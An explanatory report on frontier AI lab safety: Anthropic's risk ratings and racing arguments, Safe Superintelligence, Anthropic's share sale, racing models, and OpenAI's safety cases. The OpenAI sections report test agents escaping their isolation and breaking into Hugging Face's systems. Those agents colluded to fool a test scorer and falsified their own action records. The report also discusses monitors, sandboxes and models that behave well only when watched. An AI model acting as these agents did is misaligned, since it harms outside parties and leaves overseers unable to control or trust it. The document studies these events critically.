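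Anthropic bases the rating on several claims. It judges that expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is "low", and that undetected severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in many situations is "very unlikely". If such misalignment existed, Anthropic thinks its precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. These terms are hard to compare with a risk limit, because one reader may take "low" to mean one in 1,000 and another one in a million.

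The rating also covers only existing models, as Mowshowitz points out, though it takes into account the ways they might corrupt their successors. One of these existing models is Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a passage about this model in which the company described itself as "less confident" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect increases in capability.

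Even for existing models, some safeguards had failed without anyone noticing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a setting meant for internal use that turned off the filters against biological weapons for contractors who rated the models' answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting also turned off the logging, so finding dangerous conversations later required going back to the raw transcripts. When Anthropic finally had a model search them, the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these, and deliberate safety testing accounted for all but 62 of the rest.

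Mowshowitz raises a similar problem with the misalignment rating, which relies partly on Anthropic's ability to notice bad behaviour. Its models had unintended internet access during tests on 141,006 occasions, and some broke into real websites. Anthropic found out only when an accident at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic for disclosing much that it could have kept quiet, and a lab that never looked for such problems would be worse. But a "low" rating is less reliable if the safeguards it assumes can miss behaviour like this.

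Outside review has been limited so far. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future because Anthropic has now promised independent evaluators much fuller access.

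### When joining the race lowers the risk

A simple model with invented numbers shows what Amodei's argument depends on. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 15% if Anthropic builds superintelligence first and 30% if another company does. If Anthropic is certain to be first, its participation halves the risk and saves an expected 1.2 billion lives. Someone who believed this would have an excellent reason to work at Anthropic.

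They would have no reason to call the company safe. Spread evenly over ten years, 15% comes to about 1.6% a year, or 1.6 million times Stuart Russell's proposed limit of one in 100 million.

Joining a race also doesn't mean winning it. If q is the chance that Anthropic comes first, then:

total risk = 15% × q + 30% × (1 − q)

With one chance in three, the total is 25%, so Anthropic's presence removes five percentage points of risk instead of fifteen.

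So far the model leaves out the possibility that Anthropic speeds up its rivals. If it does, every company has less time for safety work, and the 15% and the 30% both rise. The table shows how large a proportional rise would cancel the benefit of having Anthropic in the race.

| Chance that Anthropic is first | Total risk if the race doesn't speed up | Rise that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
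| 100% | 15% | 100% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 33% |
| 33% | 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 28.5% | 5% |

If the careful lab has a one-in-three chance of coming first, a faster race that raises the risk by a fifth takes the total from 25% back to 30%. If it raises the risk by more than that, the world would have been better off without the lab, so a lab that is unlikely to come first can justify only a very small speed-up of the race.

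The race to the top strengthens Anthropic's claim. Suppose its example reduces the risk from rivals from 30% to 24%. With one chance in three of Anthropic coming first, the total falls to 21%, and a faster race would have to raise that risk by 43% to cancel the benefit. Even if Anthropic never came first, it would still help, since the total would be 24%. Amodei mentions in a footnote that a company that is behind can still lead others to improve, though less strongly. Mowshowitz argues in response that a company that can set a good example from second place has less excuse for racing to be first. He also considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate".

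A further difficulty is that rivals don't disappear when one company finishes. If Anthropic builds superintelligence with a 15% risk, and a rival later builds its own with the original 30%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.85 × 0.70 = 40.5%

That is worse than the 30% from the rival alone. To lower the total risk, Anthropic would have to use its lead to bring the rival's risk below about 18%, perhaps by sharing its methods or helping governments enforce a standard. If a second careless company would otherwise have taken Anthropic's place, the total risk would have been 51%, and Anthropic's presence would be an improvement. The argument therefore depends heavily on where Anthropic's researchers and investors would otherwise have gone. Its founders came from OpenAI, so at the start they increased the number of labs by one.

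Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, and these quantities are even harder to estimate than the extinction risk itself. Amodei points to occasions when the company gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does this, but not always. Either way, Anthropic profits from staying in the race, so it is a poor judge of whether its presence helps.

### Which risk belongs to the company

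In this imaginary world, Anthropic's superintelligence has a one in three chance of coming first and, if it does, a 15% chance of causing the catastrophe. That gives it a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe overall, yet Anthropic's presence reduces the total risk by five percentage points. We should use the 5% to judge whether the company is safe, because the reduction only measures how much safer the world is with the company in it.

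Using the second figure as a test of safety gives absurd results. Five equally careless labs might together create a 30% risk. If any one of them closed, the other four might build the same systems just as quickly, and the risk would stay at 30%. Each lab could then truthfully say that it adds no risk, so all five would pass the test and none would be held responsible for the 30%.

The reasoning also has a problem as a general rule. Founders are usually confident in their own judgement, and if everyone who expects to be more careful than the current leaders starts a company, the race gets more crowded. The race would end if everyone refused to take part. Amodei could reply that some labs will never refuse, so a careful company that does merely gives up its influence. That may be a good reason to take part, but it doesn't make the danger small.

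### Closing one company

*A frontier AI company should shut down* reverses Amodei's theory of influence, arguing that a lab could influence others by closing. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would announce that it is closing because its product might end the human race and nobody knows how to make it safe. Governments would find this harder to ignore than an essay by a chief executive who is still training models, and rivals would see that one of them was willing to stop.

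With the same invented numbers, the risk would rise from 25% to 30% if Anthropic closed and nothing else changed. Suppose the closure had some chance of leading to an international agreement that cut the risk to 5%. If that chance were one in five, closing would break even, leaving the overall risk at 25%. According to the proposal itself, a shutdown would "probably not" lead to sensible regulation or cooperation between companies, but an improbable outcome can still have a better than one-in-five chance. If Anthropic's departure also slowed the race, the chance needed to break even could be lower.

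Readers of the proposal raised practical objections. A rival could tell investors that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had lost its nerve, and invite them to back a company with better safety methods. The staff might move to other labs, or the government might seize the models for military use. Some readers suggested a milder version in which the company stops building more capable models but keeps selling its current ones. This would preserve its income and safety research for a while, and customers would lose much less.

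The proposal also includes two questions for anyone who thinks a company should shut down eventually but not yet: under what conditions should it shut down, and how would anyone know those conditions had been met? Amodei's promise to stop does not answer these questions.

### Slowing everyone down

Amodei wants the industry to slow down without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

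He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn how dangerous ones behave. Researchers can now study what goes wrong in today's models, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment.

His plan has three steps: independent evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first without waiting for anyone else. In November he proposed legislation based on five principles:

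- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would stop a company from using a much more capable model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days.
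- The law would pace the frontier as a whole, so that capabilities could not run ahead of safety and security.

The government could also block a model, even one for internal use, that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". This power would be much closer to nuclear regulation than any current American law is, though Amodei, too, doesn't define "unacceptable" with a number. It would also weaken Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause, since American rivals would have to pause as well.

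Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports much of this but thinks it falls far short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a long slowdown probably needs an international agreement. The project recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

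Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because it would delay AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states get ahead. Even if he is right about the politics, he could be wrong about the risk. If the technical problem takes ten years to solve and only two are politically feasible, no company that keeps building can make the risk "very small", however well it behaves.

In the November essay, Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. It would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland's group modeled these steps and estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, because other research continues during the six weeks. The group thinks this slightly understates the delay.

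The 14-day wait does more, provided that Anthropic keeps it up as progress accelerates, because it applies to successive models. On the group's median estimates, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are very uncertain, but even the longest delay falls well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it lets a company practise a method it may later need for much longer delays.

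## Safe Superintelligence, Anthropic's share sale and the effect of having customers

Delaying a model is expensive for a company with customers, because it still has to pay for its computers and its customers can move to a rival. If this financial pressure is what makes AI labs dangerous, a lab with nothing to sell should be much safer. Ilya Sutskever founded such a lab, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024. Anthropic, by contrast, has customers, and it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

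### A lab with nothing to sell

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), he wanted OpenAI to remain a non-profit and feared that it was developing its models too fast. In November 2023 he and other board members dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but investors and most of the staff supported Altman, who returned within five days. Sutskever left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy.

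Safe Superintelligence's founders meant to go straight to superintelligence without selling weaker models on the way. The company describes itself on its website as having "one goal and one product", with its safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". But in the same statement it commits to advancing capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and it doesn't say how it will measure whether safety is ahead or what it will do if safety falls behind.

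When Safe Superintelligence launched, Hetzner (2024) noted that it was unclear how the company would pay its bills or reward its investors. Investors still put in $1 billion in 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* reported that the next $2 billion came at a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia also invested (about $5 billion, according to Globes) and agreed to supply enough chips to increase the company's computing power tenfold.

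By then Safe Superintelligence had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Outsiders therefore have little more than its website and Sutskever's interviews by which to judge its safety work. NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested after "rare access" to the company's research, but Nvidia profits when labs buy more chips, so its investment is weak evidence that the research is safe.

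Sutskever has become less sure of the original plan. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the company still meant to go straight to superintelligence, and he answered "Maybe." He still liked being out of the "rat race", which he said forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But superintelligence might take a long time, and he now thought that people cannot prepare for powerful AI until they have seen some. He put more weight on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance", and said this might change the company's plans. He added that even under the original plan he would release the finished system gradually, and it would learn on the job as a new employee does.

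By August 2026 Safe Superintelligence had more than 50 employees, and some investors were reportedly pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. Globes reported that one of them, Gavin Baker, expected the company's first language model within days. By early December there was still no news of a launch.

A lab can come under commercial pressure before it has any customers, because investors who value a company at $32 billion expect it to sell something eventually. OpenAI is the obvious precedent. It began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to be free from the need to make money, set up a profit-making arm in 2019 to pay for computing, and released ChatGPT in 2022. Sutskever, who was there throughout, told Patel that the answer to how his new company will make money "will reveal itself".

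### Who controls Anthropic

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. This raised about $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a first public sale, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares closed 17% higher that day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

The sum is small beside what Anthropic has promised to spend. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter…* (2026) reports that the company disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic clearly expects to grow much faster than that, but a long pause in releasing better models would make that growth harder,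 and it would still have to pay its suppliers on schedule unless they agreed to wait.

Shareholders can do little to hurry the company. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk…* (2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else through a single special share. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share.

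Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. The board may therefore choose safety over profit without breaking a duty to shareholders. But the law doesn't set how much weight safety should get. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike this balance, so people without shares cannot sue on this ground, even if they think Anthropic is endangering their lives.

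There are good reasons to doubt that the structure would hold in a crisis. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. The founders can resist shareholders who want to move faster, but nobody outside can easily overrule the founders if they want to move faster themselves. Formal power may also fail when it is needed, as it did for the OpenAI board members who dismissed Altman. They had the legal right to do so, but the staff could leave and the investors could take their money elsewhere.

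Dario Amodei acknowledged part of the problem in a 2025 memo to staff about taking money from Gulf states, which Wired obtained. He wrote that investors who might pay for later rounds can gain "some soft power" over a company. He proposed taking what money Anthropic could get without conditions and refusing if investors made demands. Because Anthropic has to find $895 billion, it will have to resist such demands for a long time, from lenders and suppliers as well as shareholders.

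Other critics suspect that the companies issue warnings so that they can write their own rules. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the labs seemed to want public favour and control over their own safety protocols just when they needed new capital, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. That reply addresses the suspicion about timing better than the one about control, because a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer to write it itself.

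Eleven days after the sale, Amodei announced the six-week training delay and said that Anthropic would also hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The share price had dropped below $83 within a week of the sale. Four days after the announcement it was about 45% above that, according to Fortune. Other news affected the price too, but investors evidently did not regard a modest delay as a disaster. This was only a small test of who is in charge, and a delay that cost Anthropic half its revenue would be a much better one.

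### How a race lowers safety

A lab faces pressure from its rivals as well as its investors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the pressure from rivals.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

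A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a small amount, x. This raises its chance of winning by about x/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s and the team cares about the difference by e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added x to the risk of disaster for nothing. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

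x × s × e/μ = x/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n).

Suppose there are two teams, with μ = 1 and e = 1. If both have a safety level of 0.6, either can cut it by 0.01 and gain about 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 while losing 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so both cut. At 0.5 the gain and loss are equal and neither wants to move, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. Both would have preferred complete safety, which would have given each a one-in-two chance of succeeding instead of one in four, but either would do worse by being more careful alone.

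The table shows what happens with other values.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% |

The race is more dangerous with more teams and safer with less enmity. A larger μ also makes it safer, because a team gains little by cutting corners when capability decides the race. More surprisingly, knowledge can increase the danger. With two teams and μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and it is also 67% if each team knows both capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

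This model does not include customers. They matter only if they raise e, which they probably do, since a company with a trillion-dollar valuation has a lot to lose if a rival wins the race. But a team can also have a high e because it distrusts its rivals, wants the credit or fears a foreign government, so a lab without customers could race just as hard.

The model also presents the labs too favourably, because it assumes that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. If Evan Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, the company cannot currently choose s = 1, and it would be unable to build superintelligence safely even if it withdrew from the race.

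*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the point about numbers. It finds that once the market exceeds a certain size, firms race to build human-level AI even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more money always brings that AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below that size. So a share sale of $81 billion could in principle make the outcome safer or more dangerous.

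Under the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may be changed or removed.

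These conditions prevent the worst kind of race, in which two companies keep undercutting each other, because OpenAI may never go below the other company's safety level. But they let the most careless company set the minimum. If a rival's safety level in the racing model were 0.3, OpenAI could drop to 0.31 without going below its rival, with a 69% chance of disaster if it won. The requirement not to add meaningfully to the overall risk might stop OpenAI, but it would judge that itself while losing customers.

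### What customers do for safety

Defenders of commercial labs can point out that somebody has to pay for safety research. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that many serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If so, researchers need access to frontier models, which cost far more than a university can afford. Investors have given Safe Superintelligence $7 billion even though it has no customers, but Anthropic's customers paid more than twice that in one quarter.

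The same revenue also pays for more capable models. Sutskever told Patel that his company's research budget was closer to its rivals' than it looked, because they spend much of their computing power on answering customers and need engineers and sales staff to support their products. A lab without customers can put nearly everything into research. Customers therefore reduce how much research a lab can do per dollar, but they also bring in many more dollars. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, when Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion in total.

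Customers also want systems that work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because an agency with a more reliable chatbot takes business from its rivals. The developer, however, may spend too little, because some of the benefits of its spending go to the agencies.

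Tsoy's model covers only ordinary errors, not catastrophes. This limit matters because a travel agent can see that a chatbot gives bad advice and switch to another supplier, but can't tell whether a supplier's next AI model might escape human control. The travel agent also gains nothing by paying extra to reduce that risk for everybody else. Almost all the victims of human extinction would be people who had never bought anything from the company that caused it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general point that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace.

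The best argument for having customers is probably that wide use reveals faults. Patel argued to Sutskever that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. He said he knew of no technology made safe mainly by thinking about it in advance. Sutskever largely agreed. If a lab showed the world nothing until it had a superintelligence, outsiders could not find its mistakes while they were still small.

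This is a strong argument for releasing today's models, and it counts against the original plan of Safe Superintelligence. It is a much weaker defence of building far more capable ones, since no one could learn from a failure that caused human extinction. Commercial labs may also release models before anyone has found their faults. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that an advantage for the first company to market can lead to premature release. It also shows that companies can hold back too long because they hope to learn from a rival's experience.

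Anthropic's early history fits the view that having customers weakens a lab's restraint. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began selling Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. A year later it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as ahead of its competitors. But OpenAI had started a boom by releasing ChatGPT before Claude went on sale, so Anthropic might have changed course to gain influence even if it had not needed the revenue.

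### Danger without customers

An AI model can do harm before anyone buys it. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms and assumes that the risk of disaster comes from developing the technology, whether or not anyone uses it. It also assumes that a firm can stop developing at any time, keep the profits from what it has already built and add no further risk.

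If its rival has stopped, a firm in this model keeps going as long as further development raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster. Suppose another year of work would raise all future profits by 10% and carries an 8% risk of ending everything. The firm goes ahead because it counts a disaster only as the loss of its own profits. Real founders presumably also care about staying alive, but the calculation shows that profit alone gives a company too little reason for caution, even when it has no active competitor.

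The rule awkwardly implies that a lab with no income should accept a much larger risk than an established company, which has income from customers to lose. The established company might hope to increase its profits by 10%, but for a company that earns almost nothing, the first successful product would multiply them many times over.

Secrecy can add to the danger. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms can see at once that a rival has stopped, the race ends at a definite point. When firms find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster is certain. Armstrong and colleagues found that not knowing the teams' capabilities made a race safer, but that is different from not knowing whether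 a rival has stopped. Safe Superintelligence is secretive about both. If it stopped work for safety reasons, its rivals might not find out for months.

Governments may not find out either. New York's RAISE Act will cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and California applies the same threshold to its requirement that developers publish a framework. A lab that sells nothing falls below that threshold, no matter how much money it has raised or how capable its models are.

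## OpenAI's safety cases after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training and starting work on safety cases, which are structured safety arguments like those a nuclear operator has to make before running a plant.

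The agents were taking a hacking test in which each had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some tasks were impossible. Many agents looked for ways to cheat. They got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and hundreds joined the attack. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face and later took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

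Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It also found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when run in the set-up ChatGPT's customers use. So ChatGPT could have been a safe product all summer while OpenAI's tests were endangering another company.

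### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, and a few refused.

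The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents also tried to disguise their cheating in the records of their own actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small trials that were easy to spot. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to aim to deceive people. They did all this for a test score, so a system can evidently do serious damage without ambitious goals.

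OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigators could cover. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

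The investigators could not run the research model themselves because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They also had too many transcripts to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable". Most of those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself responsible for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. The report is still good evidence of what the agents under investigation did, but it offers no evidence that OpenAI's fixes work, because the investigators were not allowed to check them.

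### Two pauses

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. It also moved staff to security and alignment and, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), put its largest planned training run on hold. By 8 September OpenAI was training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

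OpenAI paused work again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

These pauses were expensive and no law required them, so they are evidence against the claim that a commercial lab will never stop for safety. But the second was necessary only because a model had got out again, weeks after OpenAI had tightened its controls. Both pauses also followed accidents, and pausing after an accident would be too late if the accident caused human extinction.

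### How a safety case works

Safety engineers try to determine whether a system is safe before an accident happens. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry introduced the safety case in 1965. Other industries, including healthcare and high-rise building, have since adopted it.

Suppose an AI company wants to let its staff use a new model, M, to write code and run experiments. All the numbers in this example are invented.

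The company starts by claiming that, during six months of use by its staff, the chance of M causing serious harm outside the company is below one in 10,000. "M is safe" would be too vague to test. Someone has to choose the one-in-10,000 limit before the results come in, or the company will be tempted to choose one that M can meet.

It then describes the setting: ten million tasks, no internet access, and a second AI system that monitors everything M does. Describing the setting requires drawing a boundary between the system the company is responsible for and the world around it. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that too narrow a boundary leaves out risks the designer is responsible for, while too wide a boundary makes the designer responsible for things outside its control. A reviewer who had assessed OpenAI's agents one at a time would have missed the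 danger from hundreds of them working together. The case also covers only the setting it describes, so the company needs a new one if it later wants M to help train M's successor.

The next step is to list the hazards, or ways M might cause harm. It might break into another company's systems, copy itself to outside computers, or plant flaws in the code that trains the next model. An employee might misuse it, or a foreign government might steal it. A real safety case has to address every hazard and add up the risks, but the first hazard is enough to show the method.

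For each hazard the company needs an argument. It can argue that M is unable to cause the harm, that M would not try, or that the safeguards would stop it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, have drafted templates for arguments from inability and from control, as Feakins and colleagues note. A model that writes excellent software can probably hack, so the company can't plead inability. It says instead that M would rarely try and that the safeguards would nearly always work. Suppose M attempts a break-in once in a million tasks, the monitor misses one attempt in 1,000, and the isolation of M's computers fails against one in 200 of the attempts that the monitor misses. The risk over six months is then about:

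10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/200 = 1 in 20,000

M passes because its risk is half the permitted level. But the multiplication assumes that attempts and safeguards fail independently. In July, the agents shared what they had discovered, so one agent's success made the others more likely to succeed.

The company can gather much of the evidence for these figures. If it shows the monitor 3,000 recordings of bad behaviour and the monitor catches them all, it can be about 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of that kind. By the same arithmetic, three million test tasks without a break-in attempt would support the figure of one in a million. The company can also hire hackers to try to break through the isolation.

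Nobody yet has evidence that such results also hold for a deceptive model. M might recognise the tests and behave well only in them. The 3,000 recordings would come from weaker models or from models that researchers had told to misbehave, and a deceptive model might act quite differently. Another three million tests wouldn't help, because a model that can recognise the first three million can recognise those too. The company would need a reliable way to tell an honest model from one that is honest only when it detects signs that it is being watched.

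It therefore has to state its remaining doubts and assign them probabilities. Suppose it estimates a 3% chance that M is hiding its aims, and a 10% chance of serious harm if so. That adds a 0.3% risk of serious harm, which is 30 times the limit and 60 times the calculated figure. As with the particle colliders, most of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

Somebody must also be able to reject the case and keep M switched off. The nuclear regulator has that power over a British reactor. In an AI company, it might belong to a safety team whose colleagues are impatient to use the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future regulation, which could give an official the final decision.

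An honest reviewer would reject M. The company could then gather better evidence, restrict what M may do, or ask for a limit of one in 100 instead of one in 10,000. Asking for the higher limit would at least show how much risk the company was asking other people to bear.

### What OpenAI has adopted

OpenAI introduced parts of this process in the autumn. In September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company's new model, Astra, had to pass an alignment evaluation before more staff could use it. OpenAI also monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning. Lehane promised that the company would slow or stop work that posed an "unacceptable safety risk" but, like Dario Amodei of Anthropic, gave no numerical threshold for "unacceptable".

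On 28 September OpenAI published its first guidelines for training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and how to investigate incidents in which a model was misaligned.

OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It openly acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. OpenAI continues to train models in the meantime, although a nuclear operator would not be allowed to start a reactor if it described its safety case as an aspiration.

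In November OpenAI set out what it does at each stage of a model's life. During research, it keeps the model in isolated computer environments. When staff begin to use the model, OpenAI tests its alignment and watches it closely. After release, it also has to guard against misuse by customers. The model must pass a review before moving from research to staff use, and another before release.

OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually attack the isolation to find weak points. OpenAI reports that a central system can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but a person still has to give that order. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI wants the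 most serious cases to eventually trigger a shutdown automatically.

OpenAI calculated that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would probably have been early enough to prevent the attack. But OpenAI had improved the monitor with hindsight, so it may be worse at catching new kinds of behaviour.

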